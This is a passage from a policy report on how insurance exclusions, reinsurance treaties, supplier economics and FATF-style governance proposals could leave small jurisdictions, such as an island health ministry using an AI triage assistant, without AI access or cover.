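| Tool | What the ministry would face | What the insurer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before cover | A form asking which model the assistant uses, who checks its grades and how the ministry tests it | Someone who knows which answers matter |
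| Refusal | No cover if nurses cannot overrule the assistant | The same knowledge, and readiness to lose the premium |
| Required controls | Cover only if the ministry saves every grade | Good reason to think the control reduces losses |
| Price | A lower premium for a better-run service | Loss records from many similar services, or tests that predict losses |
| Audits and tests | A yearly test on local cases, or a visit to the clinics | Specialists, and a premium large enough to pay for them |
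| Conditions on a claim | No payment if the ministry's answers were false or it has lost its records | Investigators who can reconstruct what the program did |

Asking questions is the easiest tool for insurers, because they can send the same form to every customer. The answers can also matter after an accident, when the insurer can compare them with what happened. For this reason, Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, advises companies to be careful what they tell insurers about their AI.

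Price is the hardest tool for insurers to use well because they have few records of losses from AI. A motor insurer, by contrast, can set premiums from the accidents of millions of drivers. In a survey by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Just over half of those losses were fully insured.

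Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones, because AI systems change quickly. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test a customer's system and use the scores in place of missing loss records. The tests would include red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail.

### The Verisk forms

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. A policy that covered injuries therefore arguably covered injuries involving AI, though insurers had not charged for that risk. The industry calls this "silent AI". Insurers are uneasy about it partly because one fault can cause many losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

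In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard wording for most general liability policies in the United States, introduced three optional forms. General liability insurance covers a business that injures someone or damages their property. An insurer can attach one of these forms to a policy to remove losses "arising out of" generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.
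- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The triage assistant would qualify because its model writes questions for the nurse. Even a program that returned only an urgency grade might qualify, since a grade is a kind of response.

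The ministry's negligence cover is closer to professional liability insurance, which the Verisk forms do not address. But Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis that found a similar change among professional liability insurers. Between January 2025 and January 2026, they went from not mentioning AI in their policies to either adding explicit wording about it or excluding it absolutely. The insurer Berkley has an absolute exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. It applies to several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions cover, which pays for professional mistakes.

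American insurers file new wording with state regulators, and these filings are the best available measure of interest in generative AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports these figures in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

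However, a count of filings doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion, and one insurer that files the same form in thirty states can create thirty records. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same count, which cannot support the claim in its title. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, explains that insurers often file wording to keep their options open and then apply it only to some customers. It also reports that seven insurers made over 60 per cent of the generative AI filings in the first months of 2026.

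Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) that Verisk did not know how many insurers were using them. By early December there still seemed to be no public count of policies that contain the forms.

### Why an insurance exclusion works as withdrawal

An insurance exclusion of this kind applies to careful and careless deployers alike. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes an AI-assisted engineering drawing containing an error that contributes to a structural failure. Even if staff had reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the loss arose from generative AI. A contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could face the same argument.

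The ministry would be in the same position. It could train its nurses, save every grade and test the assistant each year, and the clause would still exclude the loss. It would have to stop using the assistant or buy other insurance. According to Rosanes, Trades Coverage found no separate policy on the regulated market that contractors could buy to replace the missing cover. When ISO made a similar change for hacking, businesses could already buy cyber insurance.

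Economists have long worried that insurance encourages carelessness, a problem they call moral hazard. Losing cover could therefore make a deployer more careful, because it then pays for its own mistakes. Losing cover is more likely to have this effect on a large company that reads its policies and has assets to lose than on a deployer that cannot pay a large claim anyway or does not know that its cover has gone. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton 2026) that many companies have lost cover for AI without noticing. She has an interest in the matter, since her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk.

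Lam defends the forms by arguing that an underwriter who cannot remove a risk "might just walk away" from the customer. He has a point, because with the clause attached the ministry would still have insurance if a visitor slipped on a wet floor, whereas a bank that lost its only correspondent lost the whole service. But the forms withdraw cover from one activity without imposing any conditions on the people who continue it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that such clauses reduce ambiguity "by removing coverage rather than clarifying it".

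How much cover the clauses remove will depend on the courts. American courts generally read insurance exclusions narrowly, and an insurer may have to defend a whole lawsuit if only part of it concerns AI, according to Policyholder Pulse. If the stroke patient's family also complained that the clinic had no working ambulance, the insurer might have to defend the whole case. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad clauses could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

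The clauses could become more useful. According to Big "I", analysts at Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings, predict that some insurers will restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and can audit. Such a clause would change the ministry's conduct, because to benefit from it the ministry would have to tell its insurer about the assistant and keep records of the grades.

### Policies that cover AI

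A smaller group of insurers sells explicit cover for AI. Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and clauses, 14 of which offered some AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered a product called aiSure since 2018. It is best known for covering model drift, in which a model's performance declines because its inputs no longer resemble its training data. An outbreak of a disease that was rare in the training data could cause this in a triage assistant.

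Armilla launched its cover in April 2025 with the backing of insurers at Lloyd's of London. The cover focuses on liability for AI errors, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). AIUC began selling publicly three months later. It also publishes AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, and companies can seek an audit against it.

Outsiders can learn little about what customers must do to get this cover, or how much it would pay, because the contracts are generally not public. Leung and colleagues relied on product pages, press releases and filings, so their count reflects what insurers claim to cover. They expected that requiring stricter evidence would substantially reduce the number of products counted as covering AI. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a briefing from the law firm Fenwick, describes such cover as still at an early stage and not widely adopted.

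Trout and colleagues recommend that an insurer ask about the system's safeguards and how well the customer's staff understand AI. The insurer would also carry out or require performance tests and red teaming, both before cover begins and during the policy. An audit against a recognised standard would count in the customer's favour, and reinsurers might come to treat it as a minimum requirement. After a serious accident, the insurer could insist on a structured forensic report before settling the claim, so a ministry would need to have kept its grades in order to be paid.

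The market does not yet work the way these recommendations describe, and one of them would leave the ministry exposed if the model had changed in the week before the stroke, something the ministry could never determine. Three model providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, so a fault at one of them could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that arise from a model provider's failure, at least for now. That is prudent for the insurer, but the ministry would have no insurance for the failure it was least able to prevent, and a contract like Anthropic's would limit what it could recover from the provider to a year's fees.

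Some policies may also cover the wrong party. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* says that technology errors and omissions policies are for companies that supply AI tools, and that the organisations deploying those tools need a different kind of insurance. A software firm that sold the triage program might be insured while the ministry that used it was not.

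Insurance for suppliers could still help the ministry's patients. If the software firm's insurer required it to test the program for missed strokes, the clinics would get a safer program without any insurer visiting the island. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a similar way to influence model providers. If it were clearer who bears the losses from AI, businesses would have a financial reason to prefer audited models, and developers would have a reason to pay for audits. This approach probably suits a small jurisdiction better than direct supervision because the pressure comes from larger customers, but it cannot ensure that a nurse uses the program properly.

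### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can make a customer more or less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out when it is likely to make the customer more careful. Trout starts from the care a customer would take without insurance, which may already be too low because the customer could not pay for the harm it causes, expects the government to rescue it, faces competitors who cut corners, or is overconfident. Insurance then lowers care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's checks and conditions raise it. Trout calls the result a "net regulatory effect" if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

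Suppose the right amount of care in the triage service scores 100, and the uninsured ministry manages 60 because it is short of staff. Insurance makes the ministry worry less about lawsuits, and care falls to 50. If the insurer requires a nurse to review every grade and checks that this happens, care might rise to 75, which is better than without insurance. If the insurer only sends a questionnaire, care might rise to 55, and patients would be slightly worse off than without insurance.

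The size of the gap at the start determines how much good an insurer could do, but several other conditions determine how hard it will try:

- **The policy is large.** Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.
- **The possible loss is catastrophic.** The insurer cannot afford to wait for accidents and learn from them.
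- **The insurer is a specialist or a mutual**, which belongs to its policyholders and so benefits when they have fewer accidents.
- **Competition is limited.** An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may otherwise lose that customer to a cheaper rival.
- **The law makes clear who must pay.** Where it is vague, hiring better lawyers can cost less than preventing harm.

The evidence on pollution fits the second condition. Insurance sometimes increased small, frequent pollution, but it seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks. Monitoring can also work with small customers when it is cheap. In one American study, motorists who let their insurer track their driving for a possible discount became 30 per cent safer, although safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer.

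The island's ministry meets few of these conditions. Its policy is small, its likely losses are individual medical errors, and its local insurer probably covers hotels and lorries as well. Only the limited competition might give the insurer leverage, because a customer on an island with two or three insurers has few alternatives.

The premium is another obstacle. Trout puts the typical annual price of technology errors and omissions cover at 0.3 to 3 per cent of the policy limit, so $1 million of cover would cost the ministry between $3,000 and $30,000 a year. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 per cent of premiums in claims, which might leave about $5,000 of a $10,000 premium for commission, staff, reinsurance and profit. Flying in one specialist for a week in the clinics could use up all of it. The exit condition therefore applies to insurers too, and a tiny customer can expect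 a standard form or a refusal more often than an inspection.

Trout similarly argues that requiring many developers and deployers to buy modest cover for everyday harms would do little, because insurers would spread their efforts thinly over small policies. He would instead require a few leading model developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Because Trout works for AIUC, his doubts about insuring small deployers deserve more weight than his support for a mandate.

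### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failure, is the nearest test of the theory. Cyber insurers already use long questionnaires, and some refuse cover to customers without multi-factor authentication.

Cyber insurers seem to have priced the risk fairly well. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, together caused about $3 billion of insured losses. Yet cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, was only 32.4 per cent that year, lower than in earlier years. Premiums stayed stable until 2019. The failure of a CrowdStrike software update in 2024, which cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, did not raise premiums much either.

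These figures cannot establish that the insurers' requirements made anyone safer. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $50 in claims has a loss ratio of 50 per cent. If it raises premiums to $150 while attacks and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 33 per cent. The ratio would also fall if the insurer stopped covering the most expensive attacks. To measure the effect of a required control, researchers would have to compare incidents at similar organisations with and without it, and account for better-run organisations adopting such controls sooner.

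Other research gives reasons for doubt. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites findings that cyber insurers struggled to work out which controls reduce risk most, even as their questionnaires grew more detailed. Trout also cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that after a breach, insurers helped firms hire lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. This reduces the firm's liability but makes it harder for anyone to learn from the attack. Talesh and Cunningham studied insurers' use of new data and technology and called the effect on insurers' behaviour "largely symbolic".

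An insurer does not always need precise loss data to require a sensible control. Any security engineer can explain why multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, and a nurse's authority to overrule the assistant is a similar precaution. Checking that nurses use that authority is difficult, as is checking compliance with Anthropic's requirement for human review.

Existing cyber questionnaires may also miss what goes wrong with AI. Kenneally says standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. She founded a company that sells an alternative, so she has an incentive to quote a high number. The general point is still plausible, since strong passwords do not stop a model from misdiagnosing a stroke as a migraine.

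### Local insurers and foreign reinsurers

Local insurers in small countries usually cannot afford to cover a large loss alone. Suppose the ministry has negligence cover of $5 million. Its local insurer might pay the first $250,000 of any loss, and the reinsurer in Europe would pay the rest, up to $4.75 million. Reinsurers often accept many such policies together under one annual contract, known as a treaty, without examining each customer.

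If the reinsurer excluded AI when it renewed the treaty, the local insurer would bear any AI-related loss itself, up to the full $5 million, so it would most likely copy the exclusion into its own policies. The ministry would then lose its cover for such losses because of a decision in Europe about a whole group of policies, perhaps without anyone asking how its nurses used the assistant.

After the NotPetya cyberattack, Lloyd's of London gave insurers in its market until 2020 to state whether their property treaties covered or excluded cyber losses. Leung and colleagues think insurers are responding to AI in much the same way. The Lloyd's rule made contracts clearer, but it did not require the businesses ultimately insured to improve their security.

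A reinsurer could pass on safety requirements in the same way. It might cover AI in medical policies only if the local insurer confirmed that a clinician reviewed the AI's advice. The local insurer could check this more easily than anyone in Europe, since its staff could drive to the clinic. But they would need to know what to look for, and the reinsurer would need to decide that the business justified drafting the condition.

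Policies that cover AI can reach a customer through a similar chain. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) reports that Armilla sells on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, and that Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re back its products. Any of these firms could in principle set conditions that a clinic in a distant country would have to meet.

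There seems to be no published evidence that an insurer in the Caribbean, the Pacific or Bermuda has required a safeguard from a customer that uses AI, or has attached an AI exclusion to a local policy. The Verisk forms are for American general liability policies, and the counts of filings cover only American states and the District of Columbia. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's proposed guidance covers the AI that financial firms use themselves. So it is unknown whether foreign reinsurers have begun to exclude AI from their treaties with small-island insurers.

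Pressure could come from regulators in larger countries. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that on 30 April 2026 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority reminded insurers to deal with the AI exposures in their portfolios. It also reports that insurers had begun to add exclusions and lower payment limits for AI losses to several kinds of policy. An Australian company that insures or reinsures Pacific businesses may find it simplest to use the same wording in its Pacific policies.

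Some of the firms making these decisions have their headquarters in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. Axis Capital is based in Bermuda and Greenlight Re in the Cayman Islands, and both back Armilla's products. Hamilton, also based in Bermuda, has written a broad generative AI exclusion. The two territories' regulators therefore supervise firms that help decide what AI cover is available elsewhere, an influence that Tuvalu and Belize do not have.

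Both territories also host many captives, which are insurance companies that businesses own to insure themselves. Fenwick recommends that companies consider captives for AI losses that ordinary insurers will not cover. A captive can ensure that money is available after an accident, but the company it insures controls it, so it is unlikely to refuse cover because the company's AI is unsafe.

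## Whether AI suppliers would exclude small jurisdictions

There seems to be no published case of an AI supplier turning away customers in a small jurisdiction because its laws were weak. This is only limited reassurance, because correspondent banks also served small states for years and left only when staying became more expensive. The table compares the pressures that led the banks to leave with the position of each kind of AI supplier at the end of 2026.

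| | Correspondent bank | Model provider | Cloud platform | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for the customer's conduct | Heavy: fines, loss of dollar clearing | Light so far | Light so far | Heavy: it pays the claims |
| Fixed cost per customer | High | Very low with self-service sign-up | Very low with self-service sign-up | Low for a form, high for an inspection |
| Fixed cost per country | High: a file on its laws and regulators | Low | Low | Moderate: local law, reinsurance terms |
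| Visibility of misuse | Payments, but not the people behind them | Harmful requests, but not careless use | Amount of computing, but not its purpose | Almost none before a claim |
| Revenue from a small customer | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Common standard with country ratings | FATF's standards and lists | None in use | Only the country groups in export controls | None in use |
| Customer's alternatives | Few | Rival providers, open-weight models | Rival platforms, its own server | Few |

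Insurers are the most like banks. Model providers and cloud platforms differ from banks in liability and the cost of compliance checks, the two factors that did most to make small respondent banks unprofitable to serve.

### Liability

American authorities could fine a correspondent bank over money that belonged to its respondents' customers. Model providers and cloud platforms face much less risk, because their contracts put most of the cost of misuse on the customer and no rule in force seems to require them to examine each clinic or bank that uses a model.

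*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main regimes in the European Union, the United States and Britain that use computing power as a trigger for regulation. All of them attach duties to training a model and none to inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer therefore meets its obligations once per model, however many organisations use it. Ansari considers this a gap, because developers can now get more ability out of a model by letting it work longer on each request. If regulators fill the gap by attaching duties to inference, a supplier's obligations could grow with the number of its customers, and the smallest customers would become the least worthwhile to serve.

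Suppliers also have to guess how governments will react, as banks did after the BNP Paribas case. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic its June order before the government's new testing process could have started. The president's executive order had given the department only a consultative role in designing that process. In February the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms that could limit Claude's use in domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. A provider that cannot predict penalties has a reason to avoid risks that earn it little, although neither dispute involved a small foreign customer.

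Insurers choose to accept liability for their customers' mistakes. Unlike the banks, they have a policy limit that caps their loss on any one customer.

### The cost of checks and the revenue to cover them

A correspondent bank needed staff to check each respondent, whereas a ministry can usually open an account with an AI provider online in minutes, and software does most of the checking. Providers had little choice but to automate, because staff could not review every request by hand. Ansari points out that checks on the training of large models deal with a few identifiable customers who book long jobs, whereas inference involves vast numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs.

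The fixed cost per country also seems low for now. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all listed Tuvalu as a supported country in 2026, although its population of about ten thousand cannot bring any provider much money. They probably would not list it if doing so cost each of them even one lawyer's salary a year.

Insurers can keep a small customer cheaply only by sending it a standard form, since a small premium will not pay for an inspection.

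### Visibility of misuse

Model providers can read what their customers send, so they have less need than banks had to judge a customer by its country. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic admitted that this change had real drawbacks with customers.

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on the use of models, and found that fifteen already had commercial building blocks in production. But he judged them reliable only when the deployer cooperates and users have low to medium skill. His concern was deliberate evasion, such as a company lying about which model it is running. The island's ministry is cooperative, so most of these tools would work on it.

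Unlike harmful requests, careless use is not visible to providers. If a law made them responsible for both, they would be as badly informed as the banks were, and might rely on rough signs such as a customer's size or home country.

### Country ratings

FATF gave banks one set of standards and a public list of countries that fell short, but AI has no equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares rules in four areas and finds that only the European Union has binding general AI law in all four. Japan and Kenya have general instruments in every area but no binding law in any, and one of the twenty has nothing on general-purpose AI. The study finds that the jurisdictions largely agree on which subjects to cover but differ on almost everything else, so a supplier that wanted to refuse countries below a certain standard would first have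 to choose the standard.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries in tiers from S, the highest, to D, based partly on their rules for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. To rank above tier D, a country needs at least a basis for human oversight, for dividing responsibility, or for tracing what an agent did. On a strict reading, many Caribbean and Pacific states would probably be in tier D.

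The same study also measures cross-border enforcement, with criteria that include a cooperation agreement with another country that covers AI, joint investigations since 2024, and rulings on foreign AI providers. An island that has never had a dispute with a foreign provider has no ruling to show, much as Pacific states with few money launderers had few convictions to show FATF's reviewers. No supplier appears to use these grades, but banks scored customers by FATF's grey list without FATF telling them to, because the list was public and simple.

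### The customer's alternatives

A small respondent bank had few ways to replace a lost dollar account, but the island's ministry could change to a rival provider or an open-weight model. Some models are now small enough to need no server. The World Bank's Paschal Donohoe has argued that compact models which run on phones in local languages could speed up growth in poorer countries (Stan, 2026, *World Bank backs ‘small AI’ for developing countries*). A supplier could not switch off a model on a nurse's phone, though a model that small may be worse at recognising a stroke.

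These alternatives are weakest in the poorest places. Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem* cites a UNDP estimate that puts use of cloud services at around 15 per cent in Africa, against 71 per cent in Europe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls countries without any suitable chips a "Compute Desert". It predicts that if access becomes severely restricted and nobody offers a governed alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, countries will depend more on foreign clouds, and demand will move to providers outside Western rules.

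Exclusion would therefore probably do less immediate damage in AI than in banking, but it would be harder to notice. When Belize Bank lost its last correspondent, importers complained and the IMF sent economists. If a provider closed the ministry's account, the clinics might be using another model a month later, and few people abroad would notice.

### The exit condition for a model provider

A bank keeps an account if R > C + pL, where R is the revenue, C the cost of checking the customer, p the yearly chance of a penalty and L its size. For a model provider, R has to be the customer's payments minus the cost of computing, because every answer uses chips and electricity.

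Providers do not publish how much they earn from a small customer or spend on checking one, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the ministry pays $30,000 a year and computing costs half of that, which leaves R at $15,000. An automated identity check and the ministry's share of monitoring cost $200. The chance of a $50 million penalty over this customer is one in 100,000 a year, so the expected penalty is $500. The provider's expected profit is $14,300, which gives it a strong financial reason to keep the ministry as a customer.

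| | Left after computing | Checks | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service sign-up | $15,000 | $200 | $500 | +$14,300 |
| Yearly audit of each high-risk deployer | $15,000 | $40,200 | $500 | −$25,700 |
| Yearly assessment of the country's law, charged to this account alone | $15,000 | $60,200 | $500 | −$45,700 |
| No audit, but a one in 1,000 chance of a penalty | $15,000 | $200 | $50,000 | −$35,200 |

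Suppose a new law makes providers audit every deployer that uses a model for high-risk work such as triage, and an audit costs $40,000. The provider now loses $25,700 a year on the ministry, even though the ministry has done nothing wrong. The provider would break even if the audit cost $14,300. A remote test for $5,000 would leave it $9,300 better off with the ministry than without it, but a visit by two specialists would almost certainly cost too much. The provider could raise its price to cover the loss, but the ministry would then pay at least $55,700 instead of $30,000, and an open-weight model would begin to look attractive.

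If an audit costs $40,000, a supplier profits only from customers who spend more than about $81,000 a year. This threshold would affect a village practice in California as much as a clinic on an atoll. In a large country, though, one software company may serve hundreds of practices, and a single audit of that company might cover them all. A ministry that has commissioned its own program cannot share the cost of an audit in this way.

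A duty to assess each country's law would hurt small jurisdictions more directly, because the provider could spread the cost only over customers in that country. Suppose the provider earns one dollar a year per inhabitant after its other costs. An assessment that costs $60,000 a year would still leave it $30,000 on the island of 90,000 people. In Tuvalu it would lose about $50,000 and would do better to leave, whatever laws Tuvalu had passed. The provider would probably earn several times as much per head in a rich place such as Jersey, so it could afford to stay in one with far fewer people. If the duty covered only high-risk uses, the ministry and perhaps one bank would have to cover the whole cost, and the provider would drop them even on the larger island.

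The last row of the table covers a case with no audit, where the law makes the provider pay when a deployer's carelessness hurts someone. The provider estimates the chance of that at one in 1,000. It drops the ministry at any estimate above about one in 3,400, so the decision would rest on a guess, as such decisions did at many banks.

Some proposals would put the cost on the deployer instead. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for each deployment, which insurers and infrastructure operators would treat as a licence. An assessor would score the system on five dimensions, including human control and the quality of its records, and a low score on any one would normally mean refusal. The provider could check the certificate with software, so its costs would stay low. The ministry would have to assemble the evidence, which could include reports of attempts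 to break the system and a plan for monitoring it. The paper does not estimate what this would cost. The pass marks also depend on the jurisdiction's policy, so a country without a policy might be unable to issue certificates, and a supplier that required them would then exclude the whole country unintentionally.

### Proposals to copy FATF for AI

Several people with experience of international regulation want an equivalent of the FATF for AI. Such a body would create the country ratings and penalties that AI suppliers now lack, so these proposals matter more to small jurisdictions than any supplier's current terms.

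Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in a Fortune commentary, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), that AI companies cannot restrain themselves because any company that slows down loses ground to its rivals. She says governments have the same problem with each other. She rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, which were state programmes with identifiable sites, and finds finance a closer match because private firms compete across borders and share a risk that none of them can contain alone. Her system would start from broad norms that governments already agree on. Independent panels would then assess companies and states by results. Those that complied would gain market access, while the others would face rising costs. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China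 is essential, and that a wider coalition such as the G20 should join them.

Wagman's main evidence is that FATF changed behaviour on a large scale without waiting decades for a treaty to be ratified. Listed countries did pass laws much sooner than others, but the evidence that FATF improved results is much weaker. She calls FATF "far from perfect" but does not mention de-risking or small states. No small state belongs to the G20 in its own right, so under her plan the countries most exposed to the penalties would have little say in the norms. She prefers to judge countries on results rather than procedures, which would partly answer Mottley's complaint, but FATF's reviewers gave most small Pacific states lower scores for results than for laws.

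*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system in detail. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions. It would check, probably with something like FATF's measures of effectiveness, whether a country had adopted and could enforce common standards for the most powerful models. For example, a country would have to license the development of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

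Participating states would then restrict trade with uncertified countries. They would refuse imports that contained AI from those countries, which would barely affect Tuvalu because it trains no models. An island company that used an American model would still be using AI from a certified place. Participating states could also stop exporting chips, models and AI products to uncertified countries. A ban on chip exports alone would have little effect on most islands, but a ban on model exports would cut off the triage assistant. Trager and colleagues treat export controls as an optional part of the system, but the effect on small jurisdictions depends almost entirely on whether participating states adopt them.

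The idea comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban all the airlines of a state whose supervision falls short. Passengers can still fly to that country on foreign airlines, but a ban on selling AI models there would cut off the users.

The proposal might also require states to write the trade restrictions into their own law as a condition of their certificates. Trager and colleagues see this as a strength, because governments often fail to agree on punishing a violator, and this rule would make punishment the default. An island that lost its certificate because its only technology lawyer had emigrated would be cut off automatically unless a larger country used political capital to spare it.

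Trager and colleagues, unlike Wagman, answer the worry that small states could not keep up. The new organisation would monitor firms directly for any government that asked, and that government would keep the power to punish them. The organisation would also send experts to help write rules. This would spare a small state the cost of building an agency, and the organisation could spread its own costs over many countries. Aviation offers a precedent for this too. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and other countries donated courses.

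This is a good answer to the shortage of regulators, and it might have helped several Pacific states with money laundering, but it is a weaker answer to the exit condition. With the service in place, a provider would know that somebody competent was watching the island, which should lower p, but the island would not pay the provider any more. Trager and colleagues do not discuss what suppliers might do on their own if certificates existed. A model provider could treat a country whose certificate was under review as banks treated those on the grey list.

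In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit organisation, comes closest to admitting the danger. He recommends FATF as a template for the G7's work on AI, and acknowledges that a place on FATF's lists can reduce the money flowing into a country and damage its economy. He still suggests that it may be possible to limit access to advanced models, or to the cloud services that run them, in countries where their use looks risky. His reservation is that the G7 countries would first have to align their own policies on AI and data protection, and he proposes no protection for hospitals in countries that the G7 judged risky.

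*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests making access to AI technology or computing power depend on participation in a governance body, with import restrictions modelled on aviation. It also mentions financial and technical support to help states meet the standards. SCSP, an American think tank, proposes peer review of national regulators, with market consequences for members that fail. Only founding members and countries with a sufficiently powerful model would set the rules, so a small jurisdiction would be very unlikely to have a vote. A state's voting weight would depend largely on how many qualifying companies it hosted.

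None of these proposals was in force by December 2026. If governments adopted one that controlled the sale of models, wholesale exclusion would become a real possibility for the first time, because the law would require it instead of leaving each supplier to decide whether it was worthwhile.

### The likeliest forms of exclusion

Without such a system, a model provider is unlikely to refuse everyone in a small jurisdiction. Partial exclusion is more likely, and some forms of it have already begun.

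The mildest form of exclusion is omission from a provider's list of supported places. Gaps like those affecting Jersey and the Cook Islands in 2026 will probably continue, because a provider loses very little by leaving out a tiny territory and may not notice that it has. The gaps would become more serious if a law raised the fixed cost of serving each country. This prediction would be wrong if providers kept places the size of Tuvalu on their lists for a few years after such a law took effect.

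Governments could also order a more selective cut-off than the one in June 2026, which ended up affecting Americans too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls, a provider could apply the next order to named countries only. Schoemaker argues that this power to revoke access is a weakness separate from cost and infrastructure, since a customer can pay for a service, train its staff and still lose access because of a foreign government's decision.

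Small jurisdictions are even more likely to be excluded from the most capable models, because suppliers may choose customers by how many people an attack on them could affect. When Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model for finding security flaws, it chose those whose failure could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations were in more than 15 countries. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery named 14 of those countries, and the smallest was New Zealand, with over five million people.

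No hospital in Belize could meet a test of that kind, however good its security. The rule is defensible when access is scarce, because hospitals in Belize also benefit when a manufacturer fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system. By June the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But no one will prioritize software written for one island's tax office.

Anthropic said it intended to expand its geographical reach much further, and its Cyber Verification Program has since let smaller organisations apply for some of the same abilities. If central banks or power companies in several small jurisdictions held the highest tier of access by the end of 2027, the prediction that this tier will stay closed to them would be wrong. Providers could help outsiders check this by publishing the number of approvals and refusals by country.

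In the third form, the use of AI becomes uninsurable. This may be the most common form, because insurers face nearly all the pressures that the banks did. If a reinsurer attached a clause like Verisk's to its contracts with island insurers, the ministry could keep using the assistant but would have to pay for any accident itself. A cautious finance minister might then stop the service, and patients on the island would lose it even though no AI supplier had refused anyone. A survey of medical liability policies in the Caribbean and the Pacific would show whether this is happening, but nobody seems to have done one. If most of those policies still covered AI-assisted care after two or three renewals, the forecast would be wrong.

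The exit condition will be tested most clearly when a large market first requires providers to audit their high-risk deployers. If the condition holds, providers should mostly close the accounts of customers whose spending does not cover the audit, and a good safety record should make little difference. The comparison with banks would be too pessimistic if providers kept those customers at a loss for reputation or future growth. It would be too optimistic if providers began leaving small countries while checks were still cheap, as some banks closed accounts that were still profitable.

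## How access can be kept while requirements stand

If a law made a model provider pay $40,000 a year to audit the island's health ministry, the provider would lose money on the account and would probably close it. The government behind the law could keep the audit and prevent the closure by making the audit cheaper, letting several small customers share it, reducing the provider's fear of penalties, or paying the difference. Regulators and governments have tried versions of all these remedies in correspondent banking. *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* found that efforts in the Pacific up to 2023 had not significantly strengthened the region's banking links. Most of the newer remedies are too recent to judge by their results.

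### Fewer listings and lighter checks

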